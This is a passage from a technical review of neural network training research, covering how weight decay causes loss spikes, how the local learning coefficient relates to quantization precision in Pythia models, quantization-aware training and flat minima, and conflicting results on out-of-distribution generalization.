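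Experiments that removed normalization, or removed decay from some layers, are better evidence that the two cause the spikes together. Fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits with strong decay had spikes when they used batch normalization or LayerNorm, but not without normalization. In another small network, applying decay only to the output layer, which was not scale-invariant, prevented pronounced spikes, and sharpness at the end of training no longer clearly rose with decay. In the 187-million-parameter transformer, exempting the feed-forward layers from decay reduced the number of spikes and lowered the training loss.

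The evidence that sharpness rises with weight decay comes only from the small fully connected networks. For ResNet-50, Li and colleagues instead artificially shrank the weights of a trained network and confirmed that its sharpness rose. They do not claim that their boundary applies to transformers, which are not exactly scale-invariant.

### Why both results can be true

The two studies measure sharpness differently. Ordinary sharpness is S/‖w‖², so it can rise while S falls if the weights shrink enough. The table gives an invented example with η = 0.1, which gives a stability limit of 20.

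| Stage of training | Weight norm | Spherical sharpness | Ordinary sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a minimum | 20 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Decay has shortened the weights | 10 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Oscillations have reduced S | 5 | 500 | 20 |
| The weights have become too short | 4 | 500 | 31 |

In the first three rows, ordinary sharpness rises to the limit and stays there while spherical sharpness falls, as the theory of Lyu and colleagues predicts. In the last row, weight decay has shortened the weights faster than S fell, so a spike becomes likely. The large gradients during a spike lengthen the weights again, which helps training recover.

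Training time may also contribute to the link between decay and sharpness. Li and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a learning rate of η = 0.003. If gradients are small, weight decay would take about 11,000 steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e at μ = 0.03, but about 333,000 at μ = 0.001. The networks with weak decay may therefore have finished training before their sharpness reached the limit.

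It is less clear whether spikes improve the final network. Test accuracy rose after the spike in VGG-11, while the transformer reached a lower training loss with fewer spikes. These results are compatible because a spike can move a network to a solution that generalizes better and still slow its progress on the training data. Tracking the weight norm, S and test error in the same runs, at several decay values, would show whether spikes lead to lower spherical sharpness and whether networks generalize better as a result.

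## What rounding a trained model shows about its degeneracy

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a model's weights after training, usually to save memory. It can also be used to test degeneracy without a sampler. Rounding moves almost every weight slightly, so a solution in a large region of low loss should tolerate coarser rounding than one in a small region.

The simplest method, uniform quantization, clips each weight to a range from −r to r and then rounds it to the nearest multiple of a spacing Δ. The table shows four weights rounded on two grids. Each grid has seven allowed values, so each rounded weight can be stored in 3 bits.

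| Weight | r = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 | r = 1.2, Δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.42 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.10 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The narrow range moves the three smaller weights by at most 0.03 but the largest by 0.5. The wide range moves no weight by more than 0.19, but it rounds the smallest to zero. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (von Berg, Datres and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing this scale on five language models. It used GPTQ, a common method that rounds weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error in each layer's output. The choice of rule changed perplexity substantially at 2 or 3 bits but hardly at all at 6 bits or more. At low precision, the damage from rounding therefore depends on the method as well as on the solution.

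### From volume to bits per weight

A uniform grid divides the space of weights into cubic cells with sides of length h. If the whole cell around a minimum lies in the region where the loss has risen by less than ε, rounding within that cell cannot raise the loss by more than ε. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, replace this condition with a simpler one, that the cell's volume is no larger than the region's. With d weights, the cell has volume h^d. The region has a volume of about ε^λ, leaving out the constant and the logarithmic factor. Setting the two equal gives

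log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

The number of grid values per weight is proportional to 1/h, so the left side is the number of bits per weight, up to a constant. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, where λ = d/2, a tolerance of 1/256 requires 4 bits per weight. If λ = d/4, the same tolerance requires 2 bits per weight.

A rounding cell with the same volume as the low-loss region may not fit inside it, and Urdshals and colleagues call their condition a "surrogate" for containment. Suppose the loss is w₁², with w₂ unused, both weights lie between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.0001. The low-loss region is then a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.2, so rounding can move w₁ by 0.1 and raise the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The volume formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, but a square cell that fits inside the strip requires 6.6. A uniform grid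 gives both weights the same precision, whereas an uneven code could average 3.3 bits by using 6.6 for w₁ and none for w₂.

Uniform rounding does benefit when the loss is flat to second order along every weight. The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has the same λ as the previous loss, and λ/d is again 1/4, but it needs a very different grid. At the same tolerance, a square cell with sides of about 0.17 fits inside the region.

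The required precision also depends on curvature, which affects the constant left out of the formula. If the loss rises as aw² in every direction, each weight requires ½ log₂(a/ε) bits plus a constant, so quadrupling the curvature adds one bit per weight.

### The length of a description

Urdshals and colleagues also prove a theorem that links λ to compression without a uniform grid. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. In a two-part code, the sender first describes one function that the network can compute. The sender then transmits the data, using short codes for whatever that function makes probable. The redundancy is the extra length compared with a code based on the true probabilities. The theorem states that some two-part code has redundancy

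λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is the multiplicity from the volume law.

The leading term is the length of the function's description. The code gives shorter descriptions to functions that take up more of the weight space, so this length is −log V(ε), apart from a constant. The best tolerance ε is about 1/n. With a smaller tolerance, the description would include differences that can't be detected from n data points, and with a larger one, the encoded data would be longer. At this tolerance, the description length is λ log n to leading order, as in the free energy.

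Each doubling of the data justifies using about λ more bits to describe the network. With a million data points and λ = 50, the description takes about 1,000 bits. An ordinary model with 200 weights has λ = 100 and needs about 2,000 bits.

The proof assumes independent data points, a finite set of possible outcomes and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. It shows only that a suitable code exists. To use that code, the sender and receiver must agree in advance on a list of functions and their volumes, which is impractical for a language model. The theorem therefore does not imply that rounding individual weights gives a code close to this length.

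### Rounding the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later ones because training appeared to become unstable.

For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest number of grid values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5, choosing the clipping range that gave the lowest loss after rounding. In every model, checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC generally needed more grid values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, straight-line fits accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

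Other ways of disturbing the weights gave weaker results:

- Setting the clipping range to the largest weight, a cruder rounding method, preserved the trend but gave worse linear fits.
- Factorization, which replaces a matrix with a product of smaller ones, mostly did more damage at a higher LLC. In the largest model the relationship flattened late in training.
- Random noise proportional to each weight mostly did more damage at a higher LLC. Noise of the same size for every weight showed no simple pattern, probably because the weights changed in size during training.
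- Removing attention heads at random and retraining for 1,000 steps gave curves too rugged to compare with the LLC.

### What the correlation can support

The LLC and the required precision both rose during most of training, so a strong correlation between them is weak evidence that one explains the other. Any quantity that grows steadily with training, such as the number of tokens processed, would also correlate with the required precision. Urdshals and colleagues found that their curves looked similar when they plotted the required precision against training step rather than against the LLC. The learning rate was also changing, and in the 160-million-parameter model it fell to less than half its peak by the last checkpoints they used.

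The linear fits also exclude some checkpoints, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. The theory predicts that the LLC is proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, but the plots use the number of values itself. A high R² isn't enough to tell which relationship is right, because a straight line would still have an R² of about 0.99 if the number of values grew exponentially with the LLC and doubled over the fitted range.

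The absolute numbers do not match the formula. The LLC estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights. With an LLC of 500, 160 million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.000003 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are unrealistically low and depend on the sampler's settings. A tolerance of 0.5 is also far from the small-tolerance limit, since raising the loss by that much increases perplexity by 65%. The experiment supports the LLC as a relative measure within one training run, which is how Urdshals and colleagues use it.

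Tolerance to rounding also doesn't show that a model has learned a better function. Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, rounded all 154 published checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 4 bits. At step 1,000, rounding raised perplexity by only 1.7%, from 110. At step 77,000, it raised perplexity by 12.7%, but from 33.4, so the later model was still far better after rounding.

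### Rounding error and the learning rate

The learning rate strongly affects rounding error, and the amount of training data cannot explain this effect. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) applied GPTQ to checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its rounding error rose early, then stayed roughly level for most of that time. When the learning rate decayed, the rounding error jumped, while the loss before rounding fell.

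To separate the effect of learning-rate decay from that of the amount of training data, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. They branched off shorter runs at several points, from 12 to 82 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate in each. All the runs ended with comparable 4-bit rounding error, despite having trained on very different amounts of data.

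The trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during learning-rate decay, much as the rounding error did. The largest eigenvalue also rose early in training, but the other large eigenvalues rose with it only during learning-rate decay. Models trained with a higher peak learning rate had lower curvature and lower rounding error, even when their loss before rounding was similar. Stronger weight decay also reduced rounding error at similar loss, but by less than a higher learning rate did.

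The late growth of gradients is unlikely to cause the rounding error. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tried Defazio's correction to weight decay, which reduced this growth and changed the size of the weights but left the rounding error almost unchanged.

A second-order approximation explains why curvature matters. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it for any small change u in the weights of a trained model, where the gradient is small and the loss rises by about ½uᵀHu, with H the Hessian. Rounding errors spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 have an average square of Δ²/12. If they are independent, the expected rise in loss is

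Δ² Tr(H)/24.

Unlike sharpness, this product stays the same when scale-invariant weights shrink, provided the grid's range, and therefore Δ, shrinks with them. The trace alone is a less direct measure than the product, because shrinking weights could account for part of a rise in it.

### Averaging instead of decay

Averaging the weights from several recent checkpoints can reduce noise without lowering the learning rate. At a constant rate, random batches keep the weights moving around the bottom of a valley in the loss, and their average lies closer to the middle. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged five checkpoints taken 500 steps apart. Before rounding, the averaged model had a higher loss than models trained with learning-rate decay, but after rounding to 3 bits it had a lower loss than all of them. Their curvature measurements suggest that averaging leads to wider minima and decay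 to sharper ones.

Averaging also makes the weights lag behind the latest checkpoint, because older checkpoints have made less progress. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of average as a trade-off between this lag and the remaining noise. An equal average of five checkpoints has an average age of 2 checkpoints and leaves 20% of the noise variance. Giving newer checkpoints linearly larger weights reduces the age to 1.33 but leaves 24% of the variance. According to the paper's theory, reducing noise matters more at low precision, and reducing lag matters more at high precision. In an experiment with a 125-million-parameter model, the ranking of these two methods reversed between 4-bit and 2-bit rounding.

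Averaging checkpoints can have only a small benefit. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that averaging reduced the loss added by rounding in a 500-million-parameter model by up to 10% with simple rounding and up to 2% with GPTQ. The checkpoints were saved while the learning rate was already falling, so this experiment did not test whether averaging can replace learning-rate decay.

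### Does more training data make rounding worse?

Two earlier studies concluded that it does. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models and fitted a formula to the loss that rounding adds. For N parameters, D training tokens and P bits per weight, the added loss is proportional to

(D^0.51/N^0.34) e^(−P/0.59).

Rounding adds 42% more loss when the training data is doubled, but less when the model is larger. Past some amount of data, further training improves the original model but makes the rounded one worse.

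*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found nearly the same exponent for data, 0.53, using more than 1,500 rounded versions of Pythia checkpoints. According to its formula, rounding a 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits would raise its loss by 0.2 after about 17 trillion tokens of training. The paper suggests that rounding hurts late checkpoints because it moves their weights further than recent training steps did. This fits the learning-rate explanation at least as well, since a lower rate makes each step smaller.

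In both studies, the amount of data varied together with the learning-rate schedule. Pythia's learning rate falls gradually throughout training, so its later checkpoints have seen more data and have a lower rate. Kumar and colleagues trained separate models for each amount of data, but their schedules, including the linear decay they tried as a check, spread the decay over the whole run.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a constant learning rate followed by a short decay. The loss added by rounding then grew more slowly with data in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter model. This is good evidence that the exponent of about 0.5 is not a general law about data. Data may still have a smaller effect, because rounding error also rose slightly while the learning rate was constant.

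Armstrong found that 4-bit rounding increased perplexity by 11% at step 70,000 and by 517% at step 143,000. The effect began to grow faster when perplexity before rounding stopped improving, while the learning rate was still at about half its peak. Armstrong concludes that continued updates after this point cause the damage, not the learning rate alone. However, the study covers only one model, and much of the increase came in the late checkpoints that Urdshals and colleagues excluded as unstable.

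Armstrong also argues that the cause must be specific to the coarse 4-bit grid, because 8-bit rounding never raised perplexity by more than 1%. Yet the 8-bit increase also grew about sevenfold, from 0.11% to 0.79%. At the end of training, the added loss was 1.82 with 4 bits and 0.008 with 8 bits, a ratio of about 230. An 8-bit grid over the same range is about 17 times finer, so the second-order approximation predicts a ratio of about 290. This comparison is rough, because the two grids grouped the weights differently and the 4-bit damage is too large for the approximation to be reliable, but the small 8-bit error does not require a separate mechanism.

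### Curvature or degeneracy

The way the loss added by rounding grows as precision falls also suggests that the loss has second-order curvature in some directions. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, each bit removed multiplies the added loss by 5.4. If the loss is quadratic and removing a bit doubles the grid spacing, the factor should be 4. It is somewhat larger on a symmetric grid with few values. Going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the number of steps on each side of zero from 7 to 3, which multiplies the squared spacing by 5.4. The exact agreement is partly luck, because the formula covers several precisions and GPTQ compensates for some errors. But if the loss were flat to second order in every direction and rose at fourth order, the factor would be at least 16.

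The solutions may still be highly degenerate. In the example with the unused weight w₂, doubling the spacing also quadruples the added loss, although λ is half its value for an ordinary bowl. Uniform rounding wastes bits on unused directions, so it cannot show how many there are.

The LLC estimates in the Pythia experiment may largely measure curvature. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and the spring strength γ to 300. For a direction in which the loss rises as aw², the expected estimate is then a/(2a + 10), although that direction contributes exactly 1/2 to λ. When a is well below 5, the estimate is roughly a/10. If most directions are that flat, the total estimate is nearly proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which also predicts rounding error. The correlation could then be real but provide little evidence about λ. This calculation assumes a quadratic loss and a sampler that has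 settled, which it may not have done in chains of only 100 or 200 steps.

Watts and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing the training method to reduce curvature. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights as well as at the current one. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard method. After 4-bit rounding, the SAM model's scores on standard benchmarks fell 40% less than the other model's. SAM can also change other properties of a solution, including its degeneracy, so the smaller drop may not be due to curvature alone.

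Curvature therefore explains the evidence better than λ does for rounding to 4 bits or more, but the case is less clear at 2 or 3 bits. Watts and colleagues point out that low curvature does not guarantee a small rise in loss once a change is too large for the quadratic approximation. For changes that large, the volume of the low-loss region may be more informative than the Hessian, but the exponent λ describes that volume only in the limit of small tolerances.

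## Training with rounded weights

Post-training quantization rounds the weights after training ends, so the optimizer cannot correct for the errors that rounding causes. In quantization-aware training (QAT), the network computes with rounded weights during training. Engineers adopted QAT to recover accuracy at low precision, but some researchers argue that it also leads to flatter solutions that work better on unfamiliar data.

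### One training step

A network in QAT has two versions of each weight, a full-precision copy w and a rounded value Q(w). With a grid of spacing Δ, one step goes as follows:

1. Clip each weight to the range of the grid and round it, so that Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ).
2. Compute the network's outputs and the loss with the rounded weights.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the rounded weights, and treat it as the gradient for w.
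4. Update the full-precision copy to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

After training, engineers discard the copy and keep the rounded weights.

The third part is the straight-through estimator. Q(w) is a staircase function of w, with a slope that is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The exact chain rule would therefore give a gradient of zero, and the network would learn nothing. The estimator replaces this slope with 1, usually only for weights inside the grid's range.

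The full-precision copy lets small updates add up. For example, suppose a single weight has the loss ½(Q(w) − 0.3)², a grid of whole numbers and η = 0.1. If w starts at 0.4, it rounds to 0 and the gradient is −0.3, so the copy rises by 0.03 per step. After four steps it reaches 0.52, and the rounded weight becomes 1. The gradient is now 0.7, so the next step lowers the copy to 0.45. The copy keeps crossing 0.5, and the rounded weight equals 1 in about 30% of steps. Its average is about 0.3, which would minimize the loss without rounding, but the final model can have either 0 or 1, depending on when training stops.

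### The case for flat solutions

Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024), in *QT-DoG*, argue that rounding acts like noise in the weights and that this noise steers training toward flat minima. Write the rounded weights as w + δ, where δ is the rounding error. To second order, with H the Hessian,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½δᵀHδ.

Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for post-training rounding, that the errors are independent and spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and that they do not depend on w. The gradient term then averages to zero, and so do the products of errors in different weights. Only the squared errors remain, which gives the same extra term as before:

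average L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + (Δ²/24) Tr H.

In QAT, the optimizer can reduce this term. The straight-through estimator is exact under these assumptions, because w + δ has a slope of 1 with respect to w if δ does not depend on w. The gradients at the noisy weights then average to the gradient of the average loss. Among solutions with equal loss, training would favor the one with the smallest trace, and each bit removed makes this effect about four times stronger.

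In the two-weight network with loss (1 − ab)², the average can be worked out exactly. It is

(1 − ab)² + (Δ²/12)(a² + b²) + Δ⁴/144.

Independent noise therefore has the same effect here as weight decay with μ = Δ²/12 and favors the balanced solutions near a = b = ±1. *QGen* (2024) likewise treats quantization as regularization and derives an approximate generalization bound that depends on the amount of noise. The paper reports tests on more than 2,000 image models.

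### Where rounding differs from noise

Real rounding is deterministic. On a grid with Δ = 0.5, the solutions a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 both lie on the grid, so rounding leaves them unchanged and their loss stays at zero. The noise formula predicts added losses of about 0.04 and 0.09, but the loss under actual rounding is the same for both and does not favor the flatter solution, a = b = 1.

Errors in different weights can also be correlated. At a = b = 1, independent errors with an average square of σ² add about 2σ² to the loss. Errors that are always equal add about 4σ², and errors that are always opposite add almost nothing. A network in QAT can adjust some weights to offset the errors in others, because the same weights produce the same errors at every step.

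On a coarse grid, the second-order approximation fails. For the loss w⁴ at w = 0, the formula gives no added loss, but the true average increase is Δ⁴/80. Rounding the activations, the signals passed between layers, causes another problem. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (Pang and Cai, 2025) shows that zero-mean noise in one layer generally has a nonzero mean after passing through the next. If a layer squares its input x, for example, the average output rises from x² to x² + Δ²/12. The gradient term in the expansion then no longer averages to zero.

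Javed and colleagues tested the assumption that rounding errors are evenly spread on a randomly chosen layer at 7 bits, and found that it held almost perfectly. This does not test whether the errors are independent. They also trained networks with random uniform noise instead of rounding. On PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy on unseen types of image was 84.7% without noise, 85.6% with the smallest noise they tried and 82.9% with the largest. QAT at 7 bits reached 87.8%. The largest noise changed each weight by at most 0.0001, whereas 7-bit rounding would change weights by up to 0.0008 in a layer whose weights reach ±0.1. If that range is typical, rounding improved accuracy even though its errors were several times larger than the noise that reduced accuracy, so noise alone does not explain the gain.

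Adding random noise during training can prepare a network for rounding. In *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces*, Protsenko, Kharkevich and colleagues (2026) gave each weight two trainable endpoints and drew its value at random between them for every batch. A penalty kept the endpoints at least one grid step apart. The researchers trained without rounding or a straight-through estimator, then rounded the midpoints at the end.

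This method was more accurate than learned step size quantization (LSQ), a standard form of QAT that also trains the grid spacing, in 16 of 18 image-classification comparisons at 4 to 6 bits. Both exceptions were on ImageNet, a large labeled image collection, at 4 bits. In one of them, a ResNet-18 scored 69.6%, compared with 70.2% for LSQ. One more pass through the data with LSQ raised the noise-trained network to 70.7%. This suggests that a network benefits both from tolerating rounding errors in general and from adapting to the particular errors it will have. All these tests used data from the training distribution.

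### Pushing the rounded weights back into a basin

*Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) explains QAT without relying on random errors. It describes the loss landscape near a trained model as a river in a valley. The river is a path of low-loss weights along which training can keep moving. Around it lies a basin where the loss is nearly flat, and beyond the basin the valley walls rise steeply. Rounding can move a model from the basin onto a wall. QAT computes the gradient at the rounded weights, so its updates push the weights away from the wall, while ordinary training computes the gradient in the nearly flat basin.

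Their simplest example has two weights, x and y, and the loss

½(x + u)² + (k/2) max(|y| − r, 0)².

The river runs along the x axis, u sets the position of its lowest point, r is half the width of the flat floor, and k is the steepness of the walls. Li and colleagues show how post-training rounding can fail by rotating this landscape and shifting it so that the river passes through (1, 0) on a grid of whole numbers. Methods such as GPTQ choose rounded weights using the curvature at the trained solution. On the flat floor the curvature across the river is zero, so a second-order estimate of the loss does not rise as the weights move toward the walls.

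The table compares this estimate with the true loss for a rotation of 30 degrees, u = 0.3, r = 0.5 and k = 10.

| Grid point | Distance from the river | Second-order estimate | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| (1, −1) | 0.87 | 0.020 | 0.69 |
| (0, 1) | 1.37 | 0.002 | 3.75 |

The estimate ranks (0, 1) best, although that point has by far the highest true loss of the three. Steeper walls would raise the true loss there without changing the estimate. Li and colleagues prove that this failure occurs for a range of angles, trained solutions and grid spacings.

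QAT can correct a similar error in the same landscape. The point (0.965, −0.540) is a minimum near the edge of the flat floor, and simple rounding moves it to (1, −1). Full-precision training would not move the original point, because the gradient there is zero. QAT instead uses the gradient at (1, −1), which is (1.66, −3.27), to update the full-precision copy. With η = 0.01, the copy moves to (0.949, −0.507) and then to (0.932, −0.474), which rounds to (1, 0). These two steps reduce the loss of the rounded model from 0.69 to 0.045.

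For landscapes of this kind with any number of weights, Li and colleagues prove that the rounded weights enter the basin within a number of steps proportional to 1/η. If the original model was close to a minimum, the rounded model's loss at that point is close to the original loss. The theorem does not guarantee that the weights stay in the basin. In the example above, the slope along the river pushes the copy back over the rounding boundary 18 steps later, and the wall returns it at the next step.

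The theorem also requires a wide basin. In its simplest form, the distance from the river to the edge must be more than twice the largest rounding error. With two weights rounded to whole numbers, that error is 0.71, so the distance must exceed 1.41. But the proof that curvature-based rounding fails requires a distance below 1.37 at this angle, so the recovery theorem does not cover the example, even though QAT works there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

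Their experiments compare QAT with equally long full-precision training followed by rounding. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 image classifier with 2-bit weights reached 87.9% accuracy with QAT and 84.5% with rounding after training. At 3 and 4 bits, the two methods differed by at most 0.25 percentage points for both ResNet-20 and the larger ResNet-56. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer with 3-bit weights reached 66.6% with QAT and 56.7% with rounding after training, though the second figure comes from a single run. Extra training alone therefore cannot explain the benefit of QAT at very low precision.

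The evidence that the benefit comes from a basin is less direct. Li and colleagues plotted the loss along a few directions in weight space and found flat regions with steep sides, but such plots cannot establish the shape of the loss across millions of dimensions.

They also compared learned solutions in a language model with 213 million parameters, which they had trained at higher precision before switching to a 4-bit format. The loss rose steadily along the line from the original weights to the GPTQ solution, but it first fell below its original value along the line to the QAT solution. The two directions were about 92 degrees apart, so QAT did not simply make a small correction to GPTQ's rounding. The angle is little evidence about a basin, however, because unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The experiment used one random seed. It also applied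 a short phase of QAT to an already trained model, so it cannot show which solution a language model would reach if it trained at low precision from the start.

This account explains how quantization-aware training (QAT) can restore a low loss after rounding, but it does not imply that the rounded model will generalize better than the original or that its minimum will be flatter.

### Conflicting results on unseen domains

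Javed and colleagues report that quantization-aware training (QAT) improves generalization to new kinds of data. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on several domains, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and tested it on a domain left out of training, such as sketches. Training with 7-bit weights raised accuracy on unseen domains from 63.8% to 66.2%, averaged over five datasets. On one of these datasets, PACS, rounding the weights to 7 bits only after training lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 83.7%, while two QAT methods raised it to 87.4% and 87.8%.

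Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Quantization Meets OOD*. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six visual styles, 4-bit QAT lowered accuracy on unseen domains from 40.95% to 39.14%. The researchers attribute such losses to a sharper loss landscape. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Javed and coauthors | Jiang and coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded values | weights | weights and activations |
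| Precision in this comparison | 7 bits | 4 bits |
| Pretraining | ImageNet, with labels | MoCoV2, without labels |
| Training on PACS | 5,000 steps, with rounding after step 2,000 | 5,000 steps, then 20,000 with rounding |
| PACS, training domains | 96.9% → 97.3% | 96.4% → 80.4% |
| PACS, unseen domains | 84.7% → 87.8% | 85.3% → 57.4% |
| DomainNet, unseen domains | 41.2% → 45.1% | 40.95% → 39.14% |

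On PACS, the second study's rounded model lost 16 percentage points of accuracy even on the training domains, so its poor accuracy on unseen domains is partly a general failure to learn the task. The DomainNet figures come from somewhat different tests, because Jiang and colleagues left out two domains at a time and Javed and colleagues left out one.

Jiang and colleagues first used MoCoV2 pretraining, avoiding ImageNet labels because earlier work had warned that they can leak information about the test domains. When they switched to ImageNet pretraining, without any retuning, the accuracy of their 4-bit model on paintings and other art in PACS rose from 51.07% to 76.51%. They conclude that pretraining explains the disagreement between the studies. It can explain much of the difference in accuracy, but not why one study found a gain and the other a loss. The full-precision model of Javed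 and colleagues, also pretrained on ImageNet, scored 89.8% on the same domain, and 76.51% would still be a large loss compared with that.

Rounding the activations probably also contributed to the collapse that Jiang and colleagues found. Javed and colleagues' model, with 4-bit weights and full-precision activations, scored 84.3% on the unseen PACS domains, only slightly below their baseline. Low-precision weights alone therefore do not cause such a collapse, at least with ImageNet pretraining.

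Training length could also matter. On DomainNet, Jiang and colleagues trained the full-precision baseline for 15,000 steps and used 50,000 for QAT. Accuracy on unseen domains was 39.10% at 8 bits, no better than at 4 bits. Rounding is much finer at 8 bits, so rounding error probably didn't cause the accuracy loss. Training an unrounded model for the same number of additional steps would show whether longer training did.

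The positive result has weaknesses too. On PACS, about four-fifths of the total gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.3%, while accuracy on art fell slightly. The gain also depended on the number of bits and on when rounding began. Accuracy on unseen domains peaked at 7 bits and was 85.0% at 8 bits and 86.5% at 6 bits. Starting to round at step 4,000 instead of step 2,000 reduced it to 85.1%. If the researchers chose these settings using accuracy on the unseen domains, the reported gain on PACS is too high. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because accuracy also rose by 1.0 to 4.6 points on the other four datasets.

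Neither study provides strong evidence about sharpness. Javed and colleagues measured how much the loss rose at random points a fixed distance from the solution. By this measure, QAT led to flatter minima than ordinary training or SAM, but merely rescaling a network's weights changes the result. Jiang and colleagues relied on plots of the loss surface for PACS models whose accuracy had already collapsed, so they compared solutions of very different quality. A clearer test would try every combination of the two kinds of pretraining and the two kinds of rounding, keep the training length equal, and use a measure of sharpness that does not depend on the scale of the weights.

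### Gains and losses in vision-language models

Rounding can improve one kind of robustness while harming another. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantization methods, half of them forms of QAT, to ten models that match images with text. One of their measures was calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With 8-bit weights and activations, calibration improved over the original model in nearly 40% of the evaluations, and both calibration and accuracy improved in 8.5%. On average, QAT reduced calibration error by 5%, while post-training methods generally increased it.

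They then selected the rounded models that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images. These models were on average 8.9% more accurate, in relative terms, than the originals on images with artificial noise, blur or weather effects, but slightly less accurate on natural changes of style and on unusually hard photographs. The style tests included sketches, where Javed and colleagues found their largest gain on PACS. An improvement on one kind of unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence that a model will improve on another.

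Rounded models also relied more on misleading backgrounds. Bouguerra and colleagues compared accuracy on animals in their usual surroundings and in unexpected ones. With 8-bit activations, QAT widened the relative gap by 1.6 percentage points at 8-bit weights and 9.1 points at 4-bit weights. A method that rotates the activations before rounding them caused no significant change at 8 bits, but widened the gap by 4.0 points with 4-bit weights.

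Their explanation is that a fixed grid adds similar amounts of noise to every direction in which a network's internal signals vary, so directions with little variation lose most of their information. Bouguerra and colleagues found that rounded models classified images better than the originals when using only the eight directions with the most variation, but worse when using only the directions beyond the 64th. If the dominant directions describe overall shape and the weaker ones describe fine detail, this would explain why rounded models resist noise better but handle changes of style worse. The rotation result supports the explanation, because rotation also preserved more of the information in the weaker directions.

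These measurements show that the learned function itself changed. Among models produced by post-training methods, those whose image representations stayed closer to the originals tended to be more accurate. QAT models showed no such relationship overall, but among those that improved on the original accuracy, the ones whose representations had moved further from the originals tended to do better.

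### Whether flatness predicts performance on new domains

The argument that QAT improves generalization depends on flat minima working better on unfamiliar data. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) supports this with an upper bound on the error that increases with sharpness. In its experiments on rotated handwritten digits, flatter solutions were more accurate at rotation angles left out of training. The bound limits how large the error can be but does not show that a sharper solution will have a larger error. The paper also cautions that different training algorithms change the scale of a network's features, which can affect the measured sharpness.

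Larger networks often do not follow this pattern. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* compared 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and other regularization. It used adaptive sharpness, which corrects for the size of each weight. On both ordinary test images and shifted versions of the dataset, sharpness was either almost uncorrelated with error or tended to be higher in networks that made fewer errors. Sharpness tended to follow training settings such as the learning rate, and these settings can help or harm generalization depending on the task.

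*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports a similar result using sharpness measures designed to withstand rescaling. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM often had sharper minima than unregularized networks, yet they generalized better and were better calibrated. Among the unregularized networks, flatter minima were associated with a smaller gap between training and test performance, but this relationship disappeared among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM. Predictions based on a correlation within one training method can therefore be wrong when the method changes, for example when rounding is added. The experiments tested robustness to perturbations but not accuracy on unseen domains.

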